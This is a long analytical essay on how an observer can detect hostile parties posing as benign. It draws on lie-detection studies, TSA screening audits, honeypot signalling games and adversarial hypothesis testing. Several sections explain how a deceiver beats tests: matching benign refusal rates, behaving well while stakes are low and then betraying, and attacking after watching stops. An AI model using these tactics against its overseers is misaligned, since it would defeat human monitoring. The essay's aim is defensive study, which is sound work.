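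In other studies, accuracy depends on whether people or statistical methods judge the answers. According to Parkhouse and Ormerod, a review found that interview methods that make lying more mentally demanding were 71% accurate, compared with 56% for ordinary interviews. Levine and others objected that the review had mixed human judgements with statistical analysis of transcripts. When the two were separated, people were right 62% of the time and statistical analysis 78%. Liars' answers seem to contain evidence that interviewers miss while conducting the interview.

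Questioning of this kind also works only on people who need a false story. *False Identity Detection Using Complex Sentences* points out that unexpected questions are no use against someone who just denies doing something, because there is no invented detail to ask about. An attacker who travels under their own name and really is going to visit a cousin in Chicago can answer every question about the trip honestly. The mock passengers all had invented backgrounds, so the trial did not measure how often agents would catch such a person.

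### What a probe gives away

Probing also informs the other side, because an order or a question shows what the observer is looking for. A hostile party that knows the test can prepare for it. If the operator of ICEYE-X36 had moved its satellite to see whether Cosmos 2612 followed, the operator would have revealed that it was watching.

Whether it matters that hostile parties know about the test depends on the separation condition. In the example, they know exactly what the order is and how the observer will interpret the response. This knowledge doesn't help them when obeying costs them more than 100, because passing the test would still leave them worse off than failing it. Secrecy matters when hostile parties could easily pass the test, because such a test works only until they find out about it.

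An observer can sometimes make a test harder to fake by varying the question. Suppose a benign party can answer any question about itself without effort, while a hostile party has to prepare each false answer in advance. Getting through is worth 100 to the hostile party, and preparing one answer takes effort equivalent to a loss of 20. If the observer always asks the same question, preparing for it is worthwhile. If the observer picks one of ten questions at random, each prepared answer raises the chance of getting through by only ten percentage points, which is worth 10, so preparing isn't worthwhile even for a hostile party that has seen the full list. With these figures, six questions are enough.

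The airport method relies on this. In the University of Wolverhampton's announcement, *New airport security screening method more than 20 times as successful*, Dando complained that under the older method passengers go through the same procedure every time they fly. The new method gives agents an algorithm that helps them think of different questions for each passenger. Inside Science reports that mock passengers who went through several times were caught repeatedly, so knowing how the method worked did not seem to help them much.

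The objection is more serious for honeypots, which have to hold an intruder's interest. Shinde and Doshi (2024), in *Modeling Cognitive Biases in Decision-Theoretic Planning for Active Cyber Deception*, simulated a rational intruder that knows decoy machines exist. It worked out that it was on a decoy and left after 2.4 steps on average, so the defender saw little more than a search for files. A second simulated intruder didn't know about decoys and discounted evidence against its first impressions. It stayed for 6.3 steps and carried out its whole attack.

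Shinde and Doshi intended the second intruder to model human error, but their study had no human participants, so it is unclear which of the two intruders a real attacker would resemble. An early exit is a failure for a defender that wants to study intruders, but it may be a success for one that only wants to protect its network. An intruder that suspects that every tempting file is bait has a reason to leave the real files alone.

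## Signs that imitation gives off

A hostile party that obeys an order may still give itself away. Raiders posing as fishermen can change course when told to, but they may tow their nets at the wrong speed or use the wrong words on the radio. These signs give an observer evidence beyond whether the party obeyed, so it may be able to recognize a hostile party even when the order is easy for one to obey.

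We can treat these signs as an alarm that sounds more often when a party misrepresents itself than when it doesn't. The alarm's true-positive rate is how often it sounds for parties that misrepresent themselves, and its false-positive rate is how often it sounds for parties that don't. The alarm could be a tool, such as a program that looks for impostors among AI agents, or the observer's own sense that something is off.

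### Signalling games with evidence

Pawlick and Zhu added an alarm of this kind to a signalling game in *Deception by Design* (2015). Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu then worked out the game's equilibria in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (2018). Their main example is a network of production systems, which do real work, and honeypots. The network's defender is the deceiver, and the attacker tries to find out the truth.

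1. Chance determines whether a system is a production system or a honeypot. Only the defender learns which.
2. The defender makes the system look active, as production systems normally do, or inactive, as honeypots normally do.
3. A detector sounds or stays silent. It is more likely to sound if the appearance is false, for example because simulated mouse movements follow an unnatural pattern.
4. The attacker sees the appearance and the detector's result, then attacks or withdraws.

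The attacker wants to attack production systems and avoid honeypots, and the defender wants it to do the opposite. Disguising a system carries no penalty in itself, so only the detector discourages the defender from lying. The game has no separating equilibrium, because a defender that revealed every system's type would show the attacker which ones to attack.

In the paper's numerical example, the detector raises an alarm for 90% of false appearances and 30% of true ones. The attacker's payoff is 15 higher if it judges a production system correctly rather than wrongly, and 22 higher if it does so for a honeypot. Without a detector, the attacker should attack everything if honeypots make up less than 15/37 of the network, or about 41%, and nothing if they make up more.

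The detector splits this single threshold into four. If every system looks active, only the honeypots are in disguise. The detector is then three times as likely to sound for a honeypot as for a production system, and seven times as likely to stay silent for a production system as for a honeypot. If every system looks inactive, these ratios reverse. Multiplying or dividing the attacker's threshold odds of 15 to 22 by three or seven gives the four thresholds of 9%, 19%, 67% and 83%.

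| Share of honeypots | How the defender makes systems look | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| under 9% | all active or all inactive | attacks everything |
| 9% to 19% | all active | attacks everything |
| 19% to 67% | a random mixture | takes the detector into account |
| 67% to 83% | all inactive | withdraws from everything |
| over 83% | all active or all inactive | withdraws from everything |

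In the four outer ranges, one kind of system is so common that an alarm would not change the attacker's decision, so the attacker ignores the detector.

There is no pooling equilibrium in the middle range. Suppose the defender makes every system look active. The attacker then attacks when the detector is silent and withdraws when it sounds. Since the detector sounds for 90% of disguised honeypots, only 10% of them attract an attack. Suppose the defender instead leaves one honeypot looking inactive. If the attacker again believes the appearance unless the detector sounds, it will attack this honeypot in the 30% of cases where the detector gives a false alarm, so the defender does better by dropping the disguise.

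The attacker can't prevent this by treating inactive systems differently. If it always attacked them, the defender would leave its honeypots inactive, and if it never attacked them, the defender would make its production systems look inactive. Pooling also fails when the detector rarely sounds, but for the opposite reason. The defender would then gain by disguising the systems that look like what they are, because the attacker probably wouldn't notice.

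The defender therefore has to randomise. When 28% of the systems are honeypots, it disguises 53% of the honeypots and 9% of the production systems. The equations in the paper's appendix reproduce these percentages, but the formulas in its main text don't. The attacker believes what it sees when the detector is silent, and disbelieves it five times out of six when the detector sounds. It judges each kind of system correctly 75% of the time, whether or not the defender disguises it, so its expected payoff stays the same even if the defender plays badly.

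### Four findings about detectors

Pawlick and colleagues draw four main conclusions, two of which they prove.

They prove that a good detector eliminates some equilibria in which nobody randomises, as happens in the middle range above. That range widens as the detector improves.

They also prove that detectors with high true-positive rates lead to more honest signalling than detectors with low false-positive rates. The proof assumes that the attacker gains as much from recognising a production system as from recognising a honeypot. For example, suppose one detector raises an alarm for 90% of false appearances and 30% of true ones, while another does so for 70% and 10%, so that both have a 60-point gap between the rates. In the middle range with equal stakes, 75% of systems look like what they are under the first detector, but only 25% do under the second.

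This extra honesty doesn't help the attacker, which is right 75% of the time with either detector because it knows that appearances are mostly true with one and mostly false with the other.

The third finding is that the attacker does best with a detector that makes both kinds of error equally often. Pawlick and colleagues base this on numerical experiments and leave a general proof for later, but their formulas make it easy to check in the middle range. With a detector whose rates are 80% and 20%, also a gap of 60 points, the attacker is right 80% of the time.

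The last finding is that a deceiver sometimes benefits when its opponent gets a better detector. This also comes from a numerical example, which is enough to show that it can happen. If 10% of systems are honeypots and the attacker's detector is poor, the attacker ignores it and attacks everything, including the production systems that the defender most wants to protect. With a good detector, the attacker sometimes withdraws, so the defender fools the attacker less often with honeypots but loses fewer production systems. When 40% of systems are honeypots, however, the defender is better off if the detector is poor.

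*Quantitative Models of Imperfect Deception in Network Security* (Pawlick and Zhu, 2017) found the same benefit to the deceiver in a shorter version of the model.

### An alarm in the running example

These results don't carry over directly to an approaching party. The defender wants the attacker to misjudge both types of system, whereas a benign captain wants the observer to recognise him and has no reason to pose as a smuggler. The last finding depends on this difference, because the defender gains when the attacker mistakes production systems for honeypots, and an approaching hostile party has nothing comparable to gain from an alarm.

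To add the alarm to the running example, suppose it sounds for 60% of hostile parties that obey and 5% of benign parties that obey. It gives no information about parties that refuse, because they aren't imitating anyone.

An obedient party is 12 times as likely to set off the alarm if it is hostile. If the alarm goes off, the observer's belief that the party is hostile rises from 4.5% to 36%, well over the threshold of 9.1%, so the observer stops the party. If the alarm stays silent, the belief falls to 2% and the observer lets the party pass.

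A hostile party that obeys now gets through only 40% of the time, so obeying is worth 40 − 20 = 20 to it instead of 80. It will randomise only if refusing is also worth 20, so the observer must stop 80% of refusers. Hostile parties still obey 81% of the time, because the alarm doesn't affect refusals.

| | Without the alarm | With the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile parties that obey | 81% | 81% |
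| Refusers that the observer stops | 20% | 80% |
| Detection rate | 3.8% | 63.8% |
| False alarm rate | 2% | 12.5% |
| Hostile party's expected payoff | 80 | 20 |
| Observer's expected loss | 5 | 3.0 |

The whole saving comes from stopping obedient parties that set off the alarm. Out of every 100 approaching parties, the observer stops about 2.4 hostile ones and 4.3 benign ones this way. Stopping the hostile ones avoids a loss of 243 and stopping the benign ones adds a loss of 43, so the net saving is 2 per approaching party. As before, the observer saves nothing by stopping more refusers.

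Most of the benign parties that the observer stops have not set off the alarm. The observer stops 12.5% of benign parties, made up of 4.5% that obeyed but triggered a false positive and 8% that failed to obey. The alarm makes refusing more attractive to hostile parties relative to obeying, so the observer has to stop refusers more often, including benign ones such as a captain with a broken radio.

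An even better alarm would change what hostile parties do. If it caught more than 80% of those that obeyed, and the observer always acted on it, hostile parties would do better to refuse and be stopped than to obey. But they can't all refuse, because then every alarm would be a false positive and the observer would ignore it. With a true-positive rate of 90%, hostile parties obey about 9.5% of the time, the observer stops about 89% of the obedient parties that set off the alarm, and the observer's expected loss falls to 1.4.

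In equilibrium, the odds that an obedient party is hostile are about 1 to 21, and the observer should act only if they are above 1 to 10. An alarm is therefore useless unless it sounds at least 2.1 times as often for hostile parties as for benign ones, because a weaker alarm can't change the observer's decision.

### How well people spot lies

Most observers have no detector and judge by how someone looks and sounds. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths without special training or equipment. On average they were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

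On average, people correctly identified 47.5% of lies and 61.3% of truths. They mistook the other 38.7% of truths for lies, so a lie was only 1.2 times as likely as a truth to be judged a lie. In the running example, an alarm this accurate would, when it sounded, raise the observer's belief that an obedient party was hostile from 4.5% to 5.5%, so the observer would do best to ignore it.

There doesn't seem to be a large group of experts who do much better than the average. In 20 direct comparisons, police officers, judges, psychiatrists and others with relevant experience were no more accurate than people without it, although other comparisons suggest that they are more suspicious. A few samples averaged as much as 73%, but the extreme results mostly came from small studies, where luck has more influence. Bond and DePaulo estimate that true accuracy varies between studies with a standard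 deviation of only about 4.5 percentage points.

Observers who watched silent video were right 50.5% of the time, compared with 53% for those who heard only the sound. Observers did somewhat better if they had previously seen the person they were judging, at 56% against 52% if they had not.

People also looked less honest when they had a reason to want to be believed, whether or not they were lying. In silent video, observers judged 54% of people without such a motive to be truthful, but only 47% of those with one. This is a problem for security screening, because an innocent traveller who is afraid of missing a flight also has a strong motive to be believed. Bond and DePaulo found mixed evidence on whether a strong motive also makes lies easier to spot.

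Bond and DePaulo report that accuracy also stayed within a few points of 50% in studies of murderers' lies and lies in police interrogations. They cite this against the objection that laboratory lies are often trivial and that someone with more to lose would give stronger signs. They take more seriously the limitation that people in experiments have to decide on the spot, whereas outside the laboratory they usually discover a lie days or months later, through physical evidence or from someone else. This may be why questioning passengers at airports, which gives agents something to check, works better than watching them.

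### Weak signs or bad observers

*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) found in four meta-analyses that people are bad at detecting lies mainly because liars give off only weak signs. Looking for the wrong signs, which training could help correct, matters less.

A newer experiment supports the same conclusion. In *I Told You So!*, Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026) asked 246 people which features of a statement distinguish liars from honest speakers, then asked them to judge whether each of eight short accounts of unpleasant experiences was true. As a group, the participants recognised only two of the ten features that earlier research had found informative. Those with more accurate beliefs were no better at identifying lies and at most slightly better at recognising truths.

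The participants recognised 38% of the lies but also called 41% of the true statements lies, so their suspicions were useless for detecting lies. It made no significant difference whether they watched a video, listened to a recording or read a transcript. The accounts were short and the speakers had little at stake, so the result may not apply to longer interviews.

Combining signs might work better than relying on single weak ones. Hartwig and Bond (2014) analysed 144 samples with 9,380 liars and truth-tellers, and found that statistical combinations of signs could identify lies with nearly 70% accuracy. An alarm that sounded for 70% of hostile parties and 30% of benign ones would have a ratio of 2.3, barely enough to be useful in the running example. With this alarm, the observer would catch 74% of hostile parties but stop 36% of benign ones, and its expected loss would fall only from 5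 to 4.7.

Even this may be optimistic, because a combination of signs that works on one set of people can fail on the next. A 2012 study, *Cry me a river*, examined people who had publicly appealed for the safe return of a missing relative, some of whom had murdered the relative. Four signs together separated the honest appeals from the false ones with 90% accuracy. The liars tended to raise their eyebrows, smile, use fewer words and speak more tentatively, according to UBC Magazine's *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think*.

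ten Brinke, Sprigings and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral detection of emotional, high-stakes deception*, tried the same signs on new cases. Some of them appeared again and others didn't, and overall they did no better than chance. These were lies about murder, told on television, so it is hard to blame low stakes for the failure.

### Watching passengers at US airports

The United States tested behavioural screening on a much larger scale. From 2007 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) deployed officers to look for signs of stress, fear or deception in passengers and refer suspicious ones for further screening. By 2012 about 3,000 officers were doing this at 176 airports.

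The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found little reason to think the programme worked. According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013), it had cost about $900 million. GAO reviewed four meta-analyses covering more than 400 studies and concluded that people's ability to identify deception from behaviour was "the same as or slightly better than chance". Officers at different airports also referred passengers at very different rates, and 21 of the 25 officers GAO interviewed said that some of the signs were subjective.

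A study by the Department of Homeland Security, the TSA's parent department, found that officers using the signs identified more high-risk passengers, such as people with fraudulent documents, than random selection did. But the officers knew which passengers had been chosen at random, which may have affected how they treated those passengers. The department also added airports partway through the study, so differences between seasons and airports may have distorted the comparison. GAO judged the study inconclusive.

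The department disagreed and cited a 2013 report by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. In its testimony, GAO acknowledged that RAND saw some value in behavioural signs as part of a larger system. This fits the laboratory results, because a weak sign can still change the observer's conclusion when the observer already has other evidence.

The TSA then shortened its list of signs and cited 178 sources to support it. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found valid evidence in only three of them. Most of the others were news articles, opinion pieces, presentations and similar material. The TSA had no valid evidence for 28 of the 36 signs on the new list, which included how a passenger swallowed and how wide their eyes were open. A separate GAO review (2017) found that the agency had data on how well its explosives-sniffing dogs worked, but none for its behavioural screening.

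## Repeated probes, built-up trust and delayed attack

An observer that learns little from one response can probe again. This works much better against hostile parties that don't pretend than against imitators. Wald's test reaches a decision about the former after a few orders. With imitators, a long record of good behaviour may only mean that the party hasn't yet found anything worth attacking.

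### How much evidence a response gives

Likelihood ratios multiply, so their logarithms add, and the logarithm of the ratio is a natural measure of how much evidence one response gives. Its average over the responses of a hostile party is called the relative entropy:

relative entropy = sum over all responses of (probability if hostile) × ln(probability if hostile ÷ probability if benign).

If a hostile party obeys 20% of the time, each probe yields an average of 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1), or 1.36 nats of evidence. Moving from even odds to 100 to 1 takes ln 100 = 4.6 nats, or about 3 probes. If the hostile party obeys 80% of the time, close to the 81% of the one-shot equilibrium, each probe yields only 0.044 nats and the observer needs about 104 probes.

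| Hostile party obeys | Evidence per probe (nats) | Probes needed to multiply the odds by 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.36 | 3 |
| 80% | 0.044 | 104 |
| 85% | 0.012 | 376 |
| 89% | 0.0005 | about 8,500 |
| 90% | 0 | no number is enough |
| 100% | 0.105 | 44 |

When the hostile party's rate is close to the benign rate of 90%, the evidence from each probe shrinks roughly with the square of the gap between the two rates, so halving the gap nearly quadruples the number of probes needed. If the hostile party's rate is exactly 90%, the observer's belief never moves from its prior.

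These are averages, and chance matters a lot when each response provides so little evidence. After 104 orders, about one in ten of the hostile parties that obey 80% of the time would still have a record that looks more benign than hostile. An observer that starts from odds of 1 to 19 also needs more evidence than one that starts from even odds, because multiplying its odds by 100 only brings them to about 5 to 1.

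Repetition can still help because the losses from obeying add up. In the running example, each order a hostile party obeys takes 20 off its payoff, so obeying six would take off 120, more than the 100 it gains by getting through. Six mild orders can then have the same effect as one harsh one. But where obeying takes nearly nothing off the payoff, as with answering a radio call, repetition can help only by providing evidence.

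### When the adversary chooses how to behave

A hostile party can choose how often it obeys, and statisticians have worked out how this affects a test. They start from the Chernoff-Stein lemma, which assumes fixed behaviour. If the observer keeps its false alarm rate below a fixed level, the best achievable miss rate falls exponentially as responses accumulate, at a rate equal to the relative entropy, here averaged over a benign party's responses. Each further order eventually multiplies the miss rate by about 0.32 if hostile parties obey 20% of the time, and by 0.96 if they obey 80% of the time.

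In *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games* (Yasodharan and Loiseau, 2019), a benign party has no strategy and gives a fixed number of responses with known probabilities. An attacker chooses its own probabilities from a set of options, some of which carry larger penalties than others. The defender sees all the responses and then decides once whether the party is an attacker. The attacker wants to pass as benign while keeping its penalty small, and the defender wants to make few errors. The game is not zero-sum, because the defender gains nothing from the attacker's penalty.

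When the defender can observe enough responses, the attacker settles on whatever behaviour takes the least effort, because the defender would see through even the best imitation it could manage. Errors then fall as fast as they would in an ordinary test against an opponent that always behaves this way.

This assumes that the attacker can't copy benign behaviour exactly, that it has a single option it would prefer if detection didn't matter, and that benign behaviour is sufficiently far from everything the attacker can do. Yasodharan and Loiseau give an example where the third assumption fails. A benign party sends the signal "1" half the time, while an attacker unconcerned with detection would send it 90% of the time and can go as low as 60% by giving up some payoff. The attacker could still gain by moving towards benign behaviour, and the error rate fell at about 0.032 nats per response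 instead of the 0.111 that the theorem would give. The defender would therefore need about three and a half times as many responses for the same accuracy.

The number of responses is fixed in that game. In Pan, Li and Tan (2022), *Asymptotic Nash Equilibrium for the M-ary Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Game*, the observer can keep asking until it is confident, and the adversary tries to prolong the test by distorting the responses, including those of benign parties. The observer knows the maximum distortion, which is too small to make the types look the same. An adversary that doesn't know which type it is distorting prolongs the test less.

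An adversary might also adjust its behaviour during the test, obeying more after a few refusals have made it look bad. In *Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing*, Modak, Bakshi and colleagues (2025) give each type a range of possible behaviour, and before every response the adversary looks at the whole record and picks any point in the range. This freedom helps the adversary little in a long test, because the achievable error rates depend only on the two points, one in each range, that are closest in relative entropy.

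Suppose hostile parties can obey at any rate up to 80% and benign ones at any rate between 88% and 92%. The observer can run the test as if hostile parties obeyed at 80% and benign ones at 88%, because any other rate a hostile party chooses gives at least as much evidence on average. The observer then needs about 178 probes to multiply the odds of hostility by 100, compared with 104 when benign parties always obey at 90%.

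The test is a modified form of Wald's. It keeps two running totals, because the closest pair can depend on which type the observer averages over, and it stops when either total reaches its limit. Letting the number of probes vary also removes a trade-off. With a fixed number, the observer can make the miss rate fall faster only by making the false-alarm rate fall more slowly. The sequential test can achieve the best rate of decline for both at once.

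Modak and colleagues assume that the two ranges don't overlap, "to make the problem non-trivial". This is reasonable for a theorem, but it excludes the most worrying opponent. A hostile party in the running example can choose to obey exactly 90% of the time, and then none of these results applies. The observer would then do better to look for a different probe than to repeat the same one.

### A record that is too good

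A hostile party may also give itself away by imitating benign parties too well. Benign parties sometimes fail to obey, so a hostile party that always obeys reveals more than twice as much per probe as one that obeys 80% of the time (last row of the table).

Suppose the observer knows that hostile parties never slip, and a party has just obeyed ten orders in a row. A benign party does this with probability 0.9 to the power of 10, or 35%, so the likelihood ratio is 1/0.35, or 2.9. The observer's belief that the party is hostile rises from 5% to 13%, above the threshold of 9.1%, so the observer should stop the party. The belief crossed the threshold at the seventh obeyed order.

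In practice, the inference from a perfect record is fragile. If only half of hostile parties were this careful and the rest were clumsy, ten obeyed orders would raise the belief that a party is hostile to just 7%. Even if all hostile parties were this careful, the belief would reach only 8.7% if half of benign parties never slipped and the other half slipped 20% of the time. The average slip rate would still be 10%, but perfect records would be much more common among benign parties. Stopping everyone with a perfect record would also stop at least 35% of benign parties.

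A hostile party that understands all this will slip on purpose, but it has to match the pattern of benign refusals as well as their rate. Refusing exactly one order in every ten, at a random point, looks almost as odd as never refusing, since only 39% of benign parties refuse exactly once in ten orders. After ten such blocks, an observer looking for this pattern would multiply its odds that the party is hostile by about 13,000.

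### Building trust and spending it

So far the hostile party has wanted the same thing at every probe. But in most relationships, betrayal would gain little on many occasions and a lot on a few. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) builds a model around this difference.

In each round, an informed sender tells a receiver the state of the world, and the receiver acts on the message. The sender is either a friend, who wants the action to be right, or an enemy, who wants it to be wrong. Some rounds matter much more than others, and both sides know the stakes before the sender sends the message. Afterwards the receiver learns whether the message was accurate, so an enemy that lies permanently loses its credibility.

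An enemy tells the truth when little is at stake, because each accurate report makes the receiver more willing to rely on it later. When a sufficiently important round arrives, it lies and exploits the trust it has built up. Until then, the receiver benefits from the accurate reports, which is one reason why it can be worth dealing with someone whose motives are unclear.

A variation on the running example shows how little small tests reveal. Suppose a boat visits a harbour repeatedly. A raid would gain a hostile crew 10 on 90% of visits and 100 on the other 10%. The crew knows which kind of visit it is, but can raid only once because the harbour would then recognise the crew. After each visit there is a 5% chance that the boat can never return.

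The value of waiting for a valuable visit is V = 0.95 × (0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × V), which gives V = 65.5. This is far more than the small gain of 10, so a hostile crew behaves perfectly on every ordinary visit. Benign crews do too, so the harbour's belief stays at 5% however many ordinary visits go by. A hostile crew would take the small gain only if the chance of never returning were above 47%.

Good conduct in a low-stakes test is therefore evidence about a party's type only if a hostile party would have been tempted to fail the test. Such conduct may still show that the party is competent, or that it isn't both hostile and impatient.

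The harbour can make small tests more useful by raising the stakes gradually, an approach that the economist Joel Watson analysed in 1999 under the name "starting small". If the gain from a raid rises by less than about 5% a visit, a hostile crew does best to raid at once, while the damage is small, because the risk that it never returns outweighs the benefit of waiting. Raising the stakes from 10 to 100 this way takes about 45 visits. If each quiet visit also sets a hostile crew back by a fifth of what it could gain by raiding, the same proportion as obeying in the running example, the stakes can rise by 26% a visit, and about ten visits are enough.

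But the harbour has to stick to the schedule. If hostile crews raid immediately, any crew that stays quiet on the first visit must be benign, so the harbour would gain by skipping the remaining steps and trusting it fully. A hostile crew that foresees this will stay quiet on the first visit and raid once it is trusted. As in the one-shot game, the observer would benefit from making a commitment but would later have an incentive to break it.

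A hostile party can also build trust by doing nothing. In a model of espionage by Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), the target knows that it has an adversary but doesn't know whether the adversary has a secret source of intelligence. An adversary that has one delays using the information so that it appears uninformed. The longer it waits, the more confident the target wrongly becomes that there is no source, and the target acts on its own plans more openly.

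### Reputation and the last few rounds

Trust-building depends on how much of the relationship is left. Game theorists first worked this out for a party that wants to seem fierce. In Reinhard Selten's puzzle, a chain store has branches in twenty towns, and in each town in turn a rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If one does, the store can share the market or start a ruinous price war. The store won't fight in the last town, because no later rivals are left to scare off. Everyone knows this, so fighting in the second-last town can't scare anyone either. The same reasoning rules out fighting in every earlier town, even though fighting early looks like a sensible way to scare off later rivals.

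*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) resolves the puzzle by adding a small chance that the store is "tough", meaning that it prefers fighting to giving in. An ordinary store then has a reason to fight, because giving in would reveal that it is ordinary.

Even a small chance that the store is tough can keep most rivals out. Suppose rivals stay out if they think the chance of a fight is above one half, and they believe there is a 5% chance that the store is tough. In the equilibrium, a rival stays out when the probability that the store is tough is greater than one half raised to the power of the number of towns left, counting its own. This threshold is 3.1% with five towns left and 6.3% with four, so the first sixteen rivals stay out and the store's reputation is tested only in the last four towns.

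When a rival enters with four towns left, an ordinary store fights 37% of the time. If the store fights, the probability that it is tough rises to 12.5%, which is just enough to leave the next rival undecided about entering. An ordinary store keeps randomising in this way until it gives in or reaches the last town, where it never fights.

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts independently reached much the same conclusion in a paper on predatory pricing in the same 1982 volume. Both papers explain how a party can gain from imitating a rare type. A hostile party that imitates a benign one is in an even better position, because 95% of approaching parties are benign.

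In these models, an observer learns nothing about the store from sixteen towns without a price war, because neither kind of store had to do anything. The observer learns most near the end of a relationship, or when the other party thinks the end is near, because a reputation is then worth least to its owner. However, that is also when a hostile party is most likely to attack.

### Attackers that hide what they want

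In *Deception in Finitely Repeated Security Games*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2019) computed such strategies for a case closer to real patrols. A defender has fewer guards than targets, and an attacker strikes one target in each of two or three rounds. The attacker belongs to one of several types that value the targets differently. The defender sees where the attacker strikes, updates its belief about the type by Bayes' rule, and moves the guards. For example, rangers might use the traps they find to learn what poachers are after.

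An attacker that thinks only of the current round, which the study calls myopic, goes for the target with the best immediate payoff and so gives away what it wants. A deceptive attacker may strike a worse target early on, so that the guards will be in the wrong place later. The computed equilibria, averaged over 220 games with random payoffs for each setting, show when this is worthwhile:

- Attackers lie most when the defender is unsure of their type, and much less when the prior is close to 0 or 1, where one strike does little to change the belief.
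- They lie more when there are more targets, which gives them more ways to mislead.
- They lie less when there are nearly enough guards to cover every target, because the misdirection then gains them little.
- With three rounds instead of two, they lie somewhat more in the first round, since they benefit from the lie for longer. Those that lied in the first round are often the ones that lie in the second.

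The prior at which attackers lie most also shifts in three-round games. Attackers in these games lie most when the defender already leans somewhat towards their true type, because they have two chances to change the defender's belief.

A defender that treated a deceptive attacker as myopic did much worse than one that allowed for deception. Allowing for deception also removed most of the attacker's gain.

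Nguyen and colleagues assume that the defender knows the payoffs of every possible type, how common each type is and how many rounds there will be, and that both sides see all earlier moves. They also assume that every type is hostile, so the defender never has to allow for an innocent party. Even under these assumptions, games with three rounds and five targets took more than 24 minutes to solve.

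They also found one case in which the attacker doesn't need to deceive. With two targets, two attacker types and one guard, if the defender announces the odds of guarding each target before every round, there is an equilibrium in which the attacker behaves myopically in every round. The proof covers only this small case and restricts how the defender can choose the odds, so it is unclear whether announcing them would discourage deception more generally.

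### What a correct model guarantees

Probability theory limits how far an observer can be misled if it knows how a hostile party would play, including how that party randomises. When the party is in fact hostile, the chance that the observer's odds of hostility ever drop to a hundredth of their starting value is at most 1%, no matter how clever the strategy is or how long the encounter lasts. The naive observer lacks this protection because its model of the opponent is wrong.

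*Asymptotic Security using Bayesian Defense Mechanism with Application to Cyber Deception* (Sasahara and Sandberg, 2023) applies this kind of reasoning to attacks on industrial equipment. In its example, malicious software may have taken over a water tank's controller and may be trying to make the tank overflow unnoticed. The defender sees the water level, knows how the tank behaves under normal control and under attack, and updates its belief at every step.

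They prove that, on average, the defender's belief in the truth never falls, and that it settles to a limit. If the belief starts above zero, the limit is also above zero, so the attacker can never deceive the defender completely. They also prove that if the attacker wants to avoid certain detection, then in every equilibrium it eventually does exactly what a normal controller would do.

The last result seems to describe perfect imitation, which is harmless in the tank because damage shows up in the water level, so software that perfectly imitates a normal controller has to keep the level normal. Perfect imitation defeats the observer in the running example because a hostile party that obeys orders at sea is still on its way to attack, and it attacks after the observer has stopped watching. Imitation is much less dangerous if the observer can keep watching and intervene when the behaviour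 changes.

The theorem holds only if the defender has the right model and considered this kind of attack possible from the start. Different control actions must also leave statistically different traces, so the theorem doesn't cover attacks that the sensors can't detect. Finally, the defender needs a countermeasure that the attacker fears, since otherwise the attacker has no reason to hide.

The most restrictive assumption is probably that both sides care only about their average payoff over an unlimited future. A single flood does not change an average over infinitely many steps, and the attacker can do harm for any finite time before it starts behaving well. The result is therefore little reassurance to someone whose main fear is a single irreversible attack.

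Sasahara and Sandberg then drop the assumption that the defender knows about the weakness the attacker is exploiting. A defender can't react to an attack it has never thought of, but the attacker may not know the defender is unaware. If the defender normally responds in ways that don't change the tank's water level, such as examining logs or raising an alarm inside the control room, the attacker can't tell from the level whether anyone has noticed. An attacker that believes strongly enough that the defender knows may give up. Here the defender, not the attacker, gains from being hard to read, and it would lose this advantage by reacting visibly to some threats and not to others.

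### When to stop pretending

Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Dynamic Games of Asymmetric Information for Deceptive Autonomous Vehicles*, simulate two drones to find out when a party pretending to head somewhere else has to turn towards its real destination. The evader has 40 steps to reach one of two harbours, named Normandy and Calais after the wartime deception. The pursuer tries to be close to the evader at the end but doesn't know which harbour it is heading for.

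The evader first flies towards the midpoint between the harbours, then turns towards its real target about halfway through. Turning later would keep the pursuer uncertain for longer, but the evader would then have to cover the remaining distance in a few steps, and the effort rises steeply with speed. The pursuer's belief about the target swings back and forth during the first half and settles quickly after the turn.

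Huang and Zhu compared three ways for a pursuer to deal with such an opponent: act at every step on its current belief, copy the evader's path one step behind, or stay put until it knew the target and then fly there. All three eventually brought the pursuer close to the evader, but acting on the current belief took much less total effort than the other two. The effort required by waiting rose exponentially with the time the pursuer took to identify the target. Waiting was worse than copying the evader's path unless the pursuer identified the target by about step 34.

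Certainty came too late to be useful in these simulations, and an observer facing an imitator often has the same problem. In the running example, an observer that waited until it was 99% sure could wait forever.

The pursuer could also bluff. It was either quick or slow to manoeuvre, and the evader didn't know which. Pretending to be the other type helped a slow pursuer but not a quick one.

The simulations assume that both drones know the laws of motion, that these are linear apart from random noise, and that effort grows with the square of the control input. Each drone plans as if its current beliefs will never change, then updates them and plans again. The evader therefore doesn't consider how a turn will change the pursuer's beliefs. Its ambiguity comes from its objective, which gives the two harbours nearly equal weight until the last step. The experiment is better evidence about how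 long a disguise remains practical than about whether an evader would choose one without being given that objective.

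## The cost of false alarms

An observer that must decide before it is certain will sometimes stop a benign party, unless it stops nobody. It could catch every hostile party by stopping everyone. Any rule in between trades one kind of error for the other, and when hostile parties imitate benign ones, the observer has to stop more benign parties to catch the same number of hostile ones.

### The detection curve

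Every rule the observer could follow is a point on a graph with the false alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical axis. The rule of stopping nobody is at the bottom left, and the rule of stopping everyone is at the top right. Engineers call the curve through the best points a receiver operating characteristic, a name that comes from wartime radar.

When nobody pretends, an observer that stops everyone who refuses an order catches 80% of hostile parties and stops 10% of benign ones. If it stops a random half of the refusers, it catches 40% of hostile parties and stops 5% of benign ones. Giving a second order offers better trade-offs. The observer can stop only those who refuse twice, which catches 64% of hostile parties and stops 1% of benign ones, or stop everyone who refuses at least once, which catches 96% and stops 19%.

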